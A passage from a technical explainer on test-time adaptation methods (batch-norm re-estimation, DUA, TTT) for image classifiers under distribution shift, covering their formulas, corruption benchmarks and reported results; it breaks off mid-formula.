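# Test-time adaptation: how TTT, TENT, DUA and RPL update a deployed classifier on unlabelled data, and why this can be attacked

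## What it means to adapt a classifier after deployment

Test-time adaptation is a family of machine-learning techniques that change a trained model while it is in use. The model has no labelled examples at that stage, so it can learn only from the inputs that users want classified. Developers usually freeze a model after training and keep it frozen for as long as it is in service. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, argue that this practice is becoming harder to defend because deployed models now meet conditions their developers could not have anticipated.

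Work on adapting deep networks in this way began in earnest around 2020, mostly with image classifiers. Four methods from those first years are still reference points. TTT trains on an extra task, TENT pushes predictions towards certainty, DUA re-estimates some internal averages, and RPL treats the model's own predictions as labels. All four start from a classifier that somebody else has already trained.

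### The classifier

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It has two parts. The feature extractor, by far the larger, is a stack of layers that turns pixels into a list of numbers called features. In a convolutional network, the usual kind in this literature, a layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern appears at each location. The classification head, often a single layer, turns the features into one raw score per class, called a logit.

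The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For a classifier with three classes (stop, give way, speed limit) and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. During training, the developers know the right answer and measure the model's error with a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. The loss here is 0.17 if the sign was a stop sign and 2.17 if it was a give-way sign. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

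The source model is the trained classifier before any adaptation. After deployment, it receives images without labels, so the cross-entropy cannot be computed. A method that continues to use gradient descent therefore needs a different loss that requires only the images.

### Distribution shift

Suppose a carmaker trains the sign classifier on photographs taken in clear weather and then sells the car somewhere foggy. The signs and their meanings are the same, but fog lowers the contrast and washes out the colours, and the classifier starts to make mistakes it never made in testing. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. Formally, if p(x, y) is the joint distribution of images x and labels y, there is a shift whenever p(x, y) in use differs from p(x, y) in training.

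Fog is an example of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images p(x) changes while the correct label for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also describes other kinds of shift. In label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, as when a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients is used in a region where the disease is common. In concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes, as when road-surface features that meant "safe" in dry conditions mean "unsafe" in wet ones. In conditional shift, the mix within a class changes, as when the "car" class consists mostly of sedans in training but of trucks in deployment.

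*Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024), a survey of more than 400 papers, found that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shift, in which the images change but the link between image and label does not. This is probably the easiest case to handle without labels, because much of what the source model learned is still correct and adaptation can concentrate on how the model represents the altered images. Unlabelled images would not reveal a change in the meaning of a label such as "safe".

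### Batch normalisation

Much of that repair takes place in one type of layer. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training, and it became a standard component of image classifiers. For each channel, the layer performs two operations on every value x:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ · x̂ + β

The first line standardises the channel's values by subtracting a mean μ and dividing by a standard deviation, so that they centre on zero with a spread of about one. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. The second line multiplies the result by γ and adds β, because a network limited to standardised values could represent less.

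The layer estimates the mean and variance, called the normalisation statistics, by averaging over data. Gradient descent learns the scale γ and shift β, called the affine parameters, along with the rest of the network's weights. The statistics can therefore be updated just by passing images through the network, but updating the affine parameters requires a loss. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the affine parameters make up under 1% of a model's parameters.

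During training, μ and σ² come from the current mini-batch, the small group of images that the network processes together. The layer computes them over all images in the batch and all locations in the channel's map, so 32 images with maps of 56 by 56 give about 100,000 values per channel. The output for an image therefore depends partly on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy thought this useful in training, but afterwards they wanted the output "to depend only on the input, deterministically". So in ordinary frozen inference the layer uses fixed statistics that summarise the training data, often a running average collected during training. With μ, σ², γ and β all fixed, the layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition per value.

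A toy calculation shows how fog affects this arrangement. Suppose a channel responds to the edges of signs, and its values over the clear-weather training data had mean 5 and standard deviation 2. A sharp edge that produces a 9 becomes (9 − 5)/2 = 2 after standardisation, which is a strong signal. If fog halves every value in the channel, the same edge produces 4.5, and the frozen layer turns it into (4.5 − 5)/2 = −0.25. With γ = 1 and β = 0, a following layer that sets negative values to zero (a very common design) erases the edge. But the foggy values have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1, and standardising with these statistics gives (4.5 − 2.5)/1 = 2 again. Real fog does not halve values uniformly, and real networks have many such layers in sequence, so the recovery is never this exact. Still, the calculation shows why fresh statistics can help without any learning. Ioffe and Szegedy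 had raised this possibility at the end of their 2015 paper, where they asked whether recomputing the means and variances might be enough to adapt a network to new data.

Batch normalisation needs enough images to estimate its statistics well. In *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018), the error of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network and common benchmark, on ordinary photographs rose from 23.6% when trained with 32 images per processor to 34.7% with two. The paper's alternative, group normalisation, splits the channels into groups and computes a mean and variance within each group for one image at a time. The older layer normalisation does the same over all the channels of an image at once. Neither method uses other images in the batch, so a network built with them has no stored statistics that could become outdated or need re-estimating.

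### Four ways to deal with a shift

The carmaker has several options, which differ mainly in the data they require. The training data is usually called the source, and the data the classifier receives in use is called the target.

The most direct option is fine-tuning, where developers have people photograph and label signs in fog, then continue training the model on those photographs. If labelling is too expensive, unsupervised domain adaptation can use unlabelled foggy photographs, but it trains on them jointly with the original labelled set, using an additional loss that aligns the two domains. Both methods produce a model that is frozen again once deployed. Test-time training, the setting of TTT, moves part of the adaptation to the time of use. Developers must prepare for this in advance by also training the network on a second, self-supervised task (one whose labels come from the image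 itself), so that this task can provide gradients later.

Wang and colleagues defined a fourth setting, fully test-time adaptation, in which the method gets only the source model and the unlabelled target images. They compared the four settings by the losses each one uses.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss in training | Loss at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | labelled | supervised, on target | none |
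| Unsupervised domain adaptation | labelled | unlabelled | supervised, on source, plus a cross-domain loss | none |
| Test-time training | labelled | unlabelled | supervised plus self-supervised, both on source | self-supervised, on target |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | unlabelled | none of its own | unsupervised, on target |

The model in the last row has still been trained, but the method makes no demands on that training, so it can start from a downloaded model. Wang and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting this. The model's owner may withhold the source data for privacy or profit, the data may be too large to ship, or reprocessing it on the device may take too much computation. Timing matters too, because the first car to drive into the fog has to read the next sign before anybody could have collected a foggy dataset. *Tempora* (2026), a study of how much the time spent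 on adaptation matters, still uses this definition, restricting the setting to pre-trained parameters and incoming unlabelled samples.

Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, use the term more broadly, to include methods that collect the entire target dataset and pass over it many times before making predictions. Xiao and Snoek call this source-free domain adaptation and keep it separate, because they take test-time adaptation to happen along with inference. The narrower definition is the relevant one for a model that must classify images as they arrive.

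### The corruption benchmarks

To measure any of this, researchers need shifted images whose correct labels they know. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, produced them by damaging existing test sets with software. Their ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

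- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million images in total. The fog is an artificial cloud texture, generated separately for each photograph. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same 15 corruptions and five severities to the 10,000 test images in each of two smaller datasets, which have 10 and 100 classes and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. The rules discourage training on the corruptions. For an adaptation method, they first appear in the test stream, the sequence of inputs that reaches the deployed model, and only the evaluator sees the labels.

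Results come in two units that are easy to confuse. Error is the percentage of images that the model gets wrong, averaged over the corruptions. Mean corruption error, or mCE, compares those mistakes with the mistakes of AlexNet, a much older and weaker network. For a corruption c, add up the model's error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = [E(c,1) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + … + A(c,5)]

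Here E(c,s) is the model's error on corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The mCE is the average of the 15 CE values, written as a percentage. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the harder corruptions from dominating the average. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a model can score above 100.

A model's mCE can be very different from its error rate. ResNet-50 has an error of 23.9% on clean ImageNet photographs, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give its mCE as 76.7. The mCE is not the percentage of corrupted images that the model misclassifies. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured an unadapted ResNet-50 at 39.2% accuracy on ImageNet-C, an error of 60.8%. Even the mCE of a nominally identical model varies between papers. *AugMix* (2019), which proposed a way of mixing distorted images into training,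 lists a standard ResNet-50 with the same clean error of 23.9% but an mCE of 80.6. A gap of a few points between results from two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

Results on the CIFAR versions are usually given as plain error, but the choice of severity matters. Wang and colleagues test only at the highest level, where their unadapted network has an error of 40.8% on CIFAR-10-C. *AugMix* averages over all five levels, and its four standard networks have an average error of 29.0%. The networks also differ, so severity may not explain the whole difference.

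An evaluator also chooses whether to restore the source model before each corruption or run the corruptions one after another without a reset. Maharana and colleagues describe the second protocol as the usual one for long-running adaptation, with 10,000 images per corruption on the CIFAR sets, 5,000 on ImageNet-C, and an abrupt switch between corruptions. The images within each corruption are independent draws, whereas consecutive frames from a car's camera tend to show the same few kinds of object.

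These benchmarks also represent only one sort of shift, which suits methods that adjust normalisation layers. Wang and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR 10.1 and ImageNetV2, test sets that other researchers had collected by repeating the original procedure. Source models do worse on both, so there is some natural shift, but adaptation did not help. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reported a similar result with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Methods that adapt normalisation layers were much stronger on corruptions than on natural shifts. A large gain on ImageNet-C is therefore good evidence that a method can handle blur, noise and fog, but rather poor evidence that it can handle a new city or camera.

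### Signal, parameters and duration

Three questions are enough to describe any of these methods, and they match three of the four dimensions Niu and colleagues use to organise the field.

1. What signal drives the update? With no labels, it has to come from the images or from the model's own output on them.
2. Which parameters move? A method can change the normalisation statistics alone, or the affine parameters, or a large part of the feature extractor.
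3. How long does the change last? In episodic adaptation the system returns to the source model after each input or batch. In continual adaptation it keeps the changes, and they accumulate.

The answer to the third question determines whom an update can affect. Under episodic adaptation, a bad update harms only the predictions for the input or batch that caused it. Under continual adaptation, one user's images affect how the model classifies the next user's, so an attacker has a reason to submit poisoned images.

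## Re-estimating normalisation statistics, and DUA

One of the smallest changes to a deployed classifier is to replace the means and variances in its batch-normalisation layers while keeping every learned weight. This only requires passing the new images through the network, without a loss function or gradients. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016) proposed this method under the name AdaBN, and in June 2020 two research groups applied it to the corruption benchmarks. DUA (Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation) is a later version that works with one image at a time.

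### Why new statistics repair the activations

The earlier calculation for fog covered one channel in one layer. In a full network, each layer takes its input from the layer before, so values that are too small in an early layer distort everything computed from them, and the errors compound on the way to the classification head. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recorded the activations (the values inside the network) of a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10-C and found that the corruptions pushed them outside the range they had covered in training. The layers that receive these values were not trained on anything like them, so there is no reason to expect sensible predictions.

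New statistics bring the values back, and a little algebra shows when they do so exactly. Suppose a corruption turns every value x in a channel into ax + b, with a positive. The channel's mean μ becomes aμ + b, and its standard deviation σ becomes aσ. Standardising with the new statistics gives

(ax + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (x − μ) / σ

which is what the layer would have produced for the clean image. Both a and b drop out, and nobody had to know what they were.

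Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, argue that real corruptions mostly do behave like this. Part of their evidence is that re-estimating the statistics recovers lost accuracy. No choice of mean and variance could do that if accuracy had fallen because noise and blur destroyed the features the model relies on. They also measured how far each corruption's statistics lay from the source statistics, and found that this distance closely tracked the model's error within each family of corruptions, such as blur or weather.

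The statistics have to be re-estimated throughout the network. When Nado and colleagues used fresh statistics in only the last normalisation layer, the model did noticeably worse than with no adaptation.

### Statistics from the test batch

The simplest version, test-batch normalisation, normalises each incoming batch with its own mean and variance, as the layer did during training. With it, Schneider and colleagues cut the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. The method lowered mCE consistently across the 25 network architectures they tried, often by about 10 points. Nado and colleagues reached an mCE of 60.3, also with a ResNet-50.

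These gains are large for such a crude method, and later work suggests that more elaborate methods add fairly little. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested a wide ResNet on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Re-estimating the statistics alone raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points, while TENT, which also updates the affine parameters by gradient descent, raised it by 13.3. The gain from re-estimation alone was 25.9 points on noise but only 4.6 on weather.

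However, small batches give poor estimates, as they do in training. Schneider and colleagues found that about eight images were enough to beat the unadapted ResNet-50, and that the benefit levelled off after 16 to 32. On a subset of CIFAR-10-C, Guha Majumdar and Saha measured 82.3% accuracy with batches of 32 and 83.6% with batches of 512, against 68.5% for the source model. So a few dozen images may be enough, but they must all share the same corruption and show a reasonable mix of classes. These conditions are hard to meet for a car entering fog, because it receives one frame at a time and each frame looks much like the last.

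Schneider and colleagues deal with small batches by blending the new statistics with the old. If μₛ is the source mean and μₜ the mean of n test images, the layer uses

μ = N/(N + n) · μₛ + n/(N + n) · μₜ

and blends the variances with the same weights. N acts as a pretend number of training images. With N = 16, a single test image gets 1/17 of the weight, or about 6%, whereas 32 images get two thirds. Even the single image brought the ResNet-50's mCE down from 76.7 to 71.4.

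Test-batch normalisation also makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, as in training, so anyone who supplies some of the images can slightly influence the predictions for the others. To test whether the method needs this dependence, Nado and colleagues computed statistics on the first batch of each corruption, froze them, and reused them for all later batches, which reduced performance only marginally. The statistics evidently have to fit the corruption, but they need not come from the batch that the model is classifying, so a system can collect them gradually.

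### DUA's update, one image at a time

Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021), in *The Norm Must Go On*, do this with DUA. It starts from the source statistics and moves them a little towards the new conditions with each image. Every other parameter of the network, including the scale γ and shift β, stays fixed. For the k-th image the procedure is:

1. Make a batch of 64 copies of the image, with random horizontal flips, random crops and rotations by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.
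2. Pass the batch through the network, so that each normalisation layer obtains a mean μₖ and variance σₖ² for each channel.
3. Shrink the momentum, which controls the size of the update: ρₖ = ρₖ₋₁ · ω.
4. Add a small constant ζ to get the step aₖ = ρₖ + ζ, and update the running statistics:

μ̂ₖ = (1 − aₖ) · μ̂ₖ₋₁ + aₖ · μₖ

σ̂ₖ² = (1 − aₖ) · σ̂ₖ₋₁² + aₖ · σₖ²

The copies make the estimate more stable, although the method can run without them, and eight copies work nearly as well as 64. Mirza and colleagues deliberately chose alterations that did not resemble the corruptions in the test. Because each σₖ² measures the spread within copies of a single image, averaging them omits the differences between images and gives a variance that is somewhat too low.

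The standard settings are ρ₀ = 0.1, ω = 0.94 and ζ = 0.005, so the step for the first image is a₁ = 0.1 × 0.94 + 0.005 = 0.099. After k images, the weight remaining on the source statistics is (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₖ), which gives the following values.

| Image | Step aₖ | Weight still on the source statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.099 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.059 | 45% |
| 25 | 0.026 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.0095 | 17% |
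| 100 | 0.0052 | 12% |

The early images change the statistics most, which makes sense because the statistics are then furthest from those of the test data. A constant step of 0.1, the usual default in training, would leave only 0.5% of the weight on the source statistics after 50 images. But about 65% of the weight would be on the latest ten images, so the statistics would fluctuate with the content of those images. Mirza and colleagues observed this instability, and found that other constant steps could adapt too slowly.

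The constant ζ gives each new image at least 0.5% of the weight in the updated statistics, so the model can adapt to a second change in the weather. Without ζ, the steps would shrink so quickly that about 20% of the weight would stay on the source statistics however many images arrived. In a test that alternated clear and foggy driving scenes, detection on clear images was at one point 5.8% worse than the original model's, but it soon recovered.

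DUA's schedule depends only on the number of images seen so far, not on how large the shift is or how reliable the new estimates are. Researchers are still working on better rules. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) uses statistical theory to derive how much to rely on the test statistics, given their bias, variance and skewness. *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition* (2026) uses blended statistics in a model that recognises hand gestures from electrical signals in the muscles, and adjusts the blend as evidence accumulates.

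### What DUA achieved

Mirza and colleagues adapted the classifier using 80 of the 10,000 test images for each CIFAR benchmark and 100 of the 50,000 for ImageNet-C. The methods they compared against used the full test sets. The table gives the mean error over the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. "Full re-estimation" means discarding the source statistics and computing new ones from the test set.

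| Benchmark and network | Source model | TTT | Full re-estimation | TENT | DUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | 49.2% | 31.4% | 32.9% | – | 26.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C, WRN-40-2 | 18.3% | – | – | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-26 | 73.2% | 68.1% | 59.6% | – | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C, WRN-40-2 | 46.7% | – | – | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 | 86.2% | 83.6% | 77.3% | – | 78.2% |

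The fall from 49.2% to 26.8% is the most impressive result here, but much of it comes from starting with a fragile network. WRN-40-2, a wide 40-layer ResNet, starts at 18.3% and has much less to gain. DUA performs about as well as TENT, 0.2 points better on CIFAR-10-C and 1.6 points worse on CIFAR-100-C. That is remarkable for a method that uses under 1% of the images and computes no gradients.

On ImageNet-C, full re-estimation was slightly better than DUA on average and far better on the contrast corruption. With contrast reduced to severity 4, the ResNet-18's error was 88.1% without adaptation, 87.3% with DUA and 64.4% with full re-estimation. This may be because DUA leaves some weight on the source statistics. If low contrast cuts a channel's values to a tenth, their true variance is 1% of the source variance. After 100 images, with 12% of the weight still on the source, DUA would estimate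 it at 0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 1%, or about 13%, and the standardised values would still be less than a third of their proper size. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because DUA cut the ResNet-26's error on the contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C from 74.6% to 27.1%.

Mirza and colleagues also tried DUA on object detection, where a model must draw a box around each object and name it. They trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on KITTI, a collection of driving scenes in mostly clear weather, and tested it on the same scenes with artificial fog and rain added. DUA adapted the detector using 25 images. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms.

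| Condition | Model | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, 30 m visibility | Source | 30.9 | 34.1 | 16.2 |
| | DUA | 51.4 | 48.5 | 33.1 |
| | Trained with labels | 71.3 | 64.5 | 63.2 |
| Rain, 200 mm per hour | Source | 80.7 | 66.7 | 54.6 |
| | DUA | 86.3 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| | Trained with labels | 92.3 | 76.1 | 78.2 |

The mean gain is 17.3 points in fog and 7.1 in rain. The gain in fog is about half of what labelled training data would have achieved. Real changes of scene gave smaller gains. When a detector trained on daytime images from SODA10M, another driving dataset, was tested on night images, adaptation raised its score for cars only from 75.3 to 77.2. The KITTI detector scored 43.6 on SODA10M without adaptation and 49.4 with it, whereas a detector trained on SODA10M scored 84.8.

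### When the stored statistics were already good

If the images have barely changed, the source statistics are still accurate, and re-estimating them mainly adds noise. Test-batch normalisation reduced accuracy in 7 of the 75 conditions that Guha Majumdar and Saha tested. Most of those 7 were mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, and the loss at the mildest brightness change was only 0.8 points. Mirza and colleagues found a larger effect with their ResNet-26. At the lowest severity of CIFAR-10-C, full re-estimation raised the error from 16.8% to 19.7%, while DUA, which keeps part of the source statistics, lowered it to 13.6%.

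Re-estimating the statistics can also fail on natural shifts. Nado and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 62.0% to 58.3% on ImageNetV2, a re-collected version of the ImageNet test set. When Schneider and colleagues tried it on ImageNet-A, a set of ordinary photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them, the error stayed above 99%. The problem here is probably the features the model learned to use, since rescaling them doesn't make them more relevant.

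Extensive pre-training also reduces the benefit. Schneider and colleagues tested a large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and re-estimating the statistics raised its mCE from 45.7 to 47.3. Training on so many blurred and badly lit photographs may leave little for new statistics to correct.

### Mixed streams and distorted distributions

The algebra above assumed that one corruption affects all images in the same way. If half a batch is foggy and half is noisy, the mean over the whole batch doesn't describe either half. Schneider and colleagues shuffled all corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, and the ResNet-50's error barely changed, from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues had more success with mixed corruptions, but they mainly reported better calibration, meaning the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely. *Bridging the Gap between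 Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) warns that using test-batch statistics can do harm when a batch mixes several domains. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds that batch normalisation is a cause of instability in such conditions and that networks with group or layer normalisation are more stable.

Even a single corruption can change a channel's values in a way that shifting and rescaling cannot undo. Suppose the values are 1, 4 and 9, and the corruption replaces each with its square root, giving 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation keeps these numbers evenly spaced, so no choice of mean and variance can restore the original spacing. Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, therefore match the whole distribution. Before deployment, they record the percentiles of every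 channel on 10,000 training images. At test time, they map each percentile of the new values to the recorded one, so a value at the batch's 80th percentile becomes the 80th-percentile value from training.

Matching percentiles helps only slightly more than re-estimating means and variances. On ImageNet-C at medium severity, a ResNet-50 scored 41.6% without adaptation, 53.1% with new means and variances, and 54.4% with matched percentiles. So re-estimating the mean and variance seems to provide most of the benefit of this kind of alignment.

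Percentile matching does not require batch normalisation, which may be the more useful result. Maharana and colleagues point out that vision transformers, a newer family of image models, use layer normalisation and so gain nothing from the methods in this section. Percentile matching raised one such model's accuracy from 60.0% to 63.8%. However, its set-up phase needs training images, which someone who has only downloaded the model may not have.

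### Changed class proportions

The most damaging case is a batch with the wrong mix of classes. A mean computed from the test images reflects both the content of the images and the effect of the fog, and the method removes both. Suppose a channel late in the sign classifier outputs 10 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else. If a third of the training images were stop signs, the mean is 3.3 and the standard deviation 4.7, so a stop sign standardises to 1.4. In a batch with 90% stop signs, the mean is 9 and the standard deviation 3, so a stop sign standardises to only 0.33, and the evidence for that class is weaker because the class is so common in the batch.

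Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested a ResNet-26 that classified clean CIFAR-10 images with 95.0% accuracy. When each batch contained a single class, test-batch normalisation lowered its accuracy by 75.1 percentage points, even though the images were uncorrupted. Most of the loss came from the later layers, where the classes are well separated and a channel may respond to only one or two of them. This is a concern for DUA, because Mirza and colleagues had found that adapting the later layers gave slightly larger gains on balanced data.

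Vianna and colleagues address this by adapting only some channels. They use labelled training images to score how sensitive each channel is to particular classes, then leave the most sensitive channels on their source statistics and adapt fewer channels in deeper layers. With single-class batches of clean images, this reduced the loss from 75.1 points to 8.0. *pFedBBN* (2025) keeps separate statistics for each class and averages them equally, so that a common class cannot dominate. However, the classes must be inferred from the model's own predictions, which are least reliable when the shift is severe.

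Such imbalances also occur outside constructed tests. Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, moved disease classifiers between three collections of leaf photographs. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics made a ResNet-50 worse in all six transfers, and across three networks the harm tended to grow with the difference in class proportions between collections. The study is small, and one of the other networks improved slightly on average, but the pattern is consistent with Vianna and colleagues' explanation.

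Mirza and colleagues ran DUA 300 times on randomly shuffled test sets and report that the order of the images does not affect the results. After 25 images the mean error was 28.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.19 points. But a random shuffle keeps the classes mixed, so the experiment gives little evidence about a stream in which one class appears for a long stretch. Once DUA's step has settled at 0.005, about 138 images halve the weight of everything before them. If a car's camera supplied 30 frames a second and DUA used them all, that would take less than five seconds.

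## Training on an auxiliary task at test time (TTT)

DUA doesn't change any learned weights, whereas test-time training (TTT) updates them by gradient descent, so it needs a loss that it can compute without labels. *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) takes this loss from a second task, whose correct answers are known for any image.

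### Predicting rotation

The system rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The task is self-supervised because the angle the system chose serves as the label. The loss is cross-entropy over the four angles, so a network that gives each angle a probability of 25% has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

To predict the rotation angle well, the network has to learn that wheels belong at the bottom of a car and that a dog's legs point down. The same knowledge helps it classify the object. Fog should make both tasks harder because the feature extractor no longer responds properly to edges and shapes. TTT relies on the assumption that changes which make the angle easier to predict will also make the class easier to predict.

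### A shared extractor with two heads

The network is Y-shaped, with a feature extractor (parameters θₑ) that feeds two heads. The main head, θₘ, predicts the class, and the auxiliary head, θₛ, predicts the angle. In the 26-layer ResNet that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, the layers form three groups and the network splits after the second, so each head contains a whole group of layers. The two heads have the same architecture except for the number of outputs.

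The developers train all three parts together on the labelled source images. If lₘ is the classification loss and lₛ the rotation loss, they minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [ lₘ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₑ, θₘ) + lₛ(xᵢ; θₑ, θₛ) ]

over θₑ, θₘ and θₛ. At test time there is no yᵢ, so the first term drops out. For a test image x, the procedure is:

1. Make a batch of copies of x with random crops and horizontal flips, as in training.
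2. Rotate the copies, predict their angles and compute lₛ.
3. Move the extractor a small step downhill: θₑ ← θₑ − η∇lₛ, where η is the learning rate.
4. Repeat if required, then classify x with the new extractor and the old main head.

The rotation loss does not depend on the main head, so the main head gets no gradient and stays fixed. The auxiliary head does get a gradient, and the system can update it too, but Sun and colleagues found that this made a negligible difference. With a single step, updating it has no effect on the class prediction, because the extractor gets the same update either way and the prediction does not use the auxiliary head.

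### Ten steps and a reset, or one step kept

The standard version of TTT is episodic. It takes ten gradient steps on copies of one image, classifies the image, and then discards the updated extractor. The online version is continual. It takes one step per image, starting from the parameters produced by the previous step, so it can gather information about the fog over thousands of images. Poisoning attacks on TTT exploit these persistent updates.

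Both versions are slow. Sun and colleagues estimate that TTT takes 2 × batch size × number of steps times as long as ordinary inference, or 640 times as long with a batch of 32 copies and ten steps. They suggest two ways to speed it up, neither of which they tested thoroughly. One is to take a single step with a learning rate of 0.01 instead of ten steps at 0.001, which worked almost as well in early trials. The other is to skip images whose rotation loss is already low. About 80% of test images fell below their threshold, and the remaining 20% included most of the images that the model got wrong.

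Sun and colleagues used group normalisation because batch statistics are unreliable when every image in the batch is a copy of the same one. They also tried batch normalisation, updating only on images with a large rotation loss. Standard TTT still worked, cutting the error on the contrast corruption by 34 points, but online TTT failed because the inaccurate statistics did more damage over thousands of steps. Group normalisation also made the unadapted network more robust to almost every corruption, so TTT's good final scores come partly from the architecture.

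### When a step on one loss lowers the other

TTT lowers the rotation loss, but users care about the classification loss. A short calculation shows when lowering the first also lowers the second. Write gₘ and gₛ for the gradients of the two losses with respect to the shared parameters θ. Suppose lₘ is β-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Then a step from θ to θ − ηgₛ satisfies

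lₘ(θ − ηgₛ) ≤ lₘ(θ) − η⟨gₘ, gₛ⟩ + ½βη²‖gₛ‖²

The inner product ⟨gₘ, gₛ⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. It is positive when they point in broadly the same direction. The last term accounts for curvature and shrinks with the square of the step. So if the inner product is positive, the classification loss must fall for any positive η below 2⟨gₘ, gₛ⟩ / (β‖gₛ‖²).

Suppose a model has two parameters, with gₘ = (3, 1), gₛ = (1, −1) and β = 1. The inner product is 3 − 1 = 2, and a step of η = 0.1 lowers the classification loss by at least 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. The gradients have opposite signs for the second parameter, but that parameter contributes only −1 to the inner product, while the first contributes 3. If gₛ were (−1, 1), the inner product would be −2, and a step of any size on the auxiliary loss would increase a convex (bowl-shaped) classification loss.

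The theorem in Section 4 of Sun and colleagues' paper has the same content. It assumes that lₘ is convex and β-smooth, that neither gradient is longer than G, and that the inner product exceeds some ε > 0. With the learning rate η = ε/(βG²), one step then lowers lₘ. Putting this η into the bound above gives a fall of at least ε²/(2βG²), which confirms the theorem and does not even need convexity. (The proof in their appendix prints the inner-product term with a plus sign, but the lines that follow only make sense with a minus.)

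The paper also analyses a small linear network in which both tasks predict a number. The inner product of the two tasks' gradients is then the product of the main task's error, the auxiliary task's error, the similarity of the two heads' weights and a positive constant. TTT therefore helps if both predictions are wrong in the same direction and both heads weight the features similarly.

None of this proves that TTT works on a deep network. The classification loss of a deep network isn't convex, and nobody knows a useful value of β for it, so the theorem gives no usable limit on the step size. The theorem also covers only one step, while the standard version takes ten, and the inner product would have to stay positive throughout. The online version depends on steps taken for earlier images, which the theorem doesn't cover. Even if the loss falls, the predicted class may not change. The system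 also can't check the condition during use, because computing gₘ requires the true label.

Sun and colleagues therefore measured the inner product in experiments where they had the labels. Across the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between the average inner product and the improvement from TTT was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online version. This is good evidence that gradient alignment matters in real networks, at least for averages over a test set, but it doesn't show that alignment can predict success on a single image.

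Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, who include two authors of the original paper, later called this theory "intuitive but shallow". Their complaint is that it replaces one unknown, the test distribution, with another, an auxiliary task whose gradients happen to agree. That seems fair, since the condition describes a good auxiliary task without helping anybody to find one. It has nevertheless survived as an assumption in later theory. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, require that

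⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

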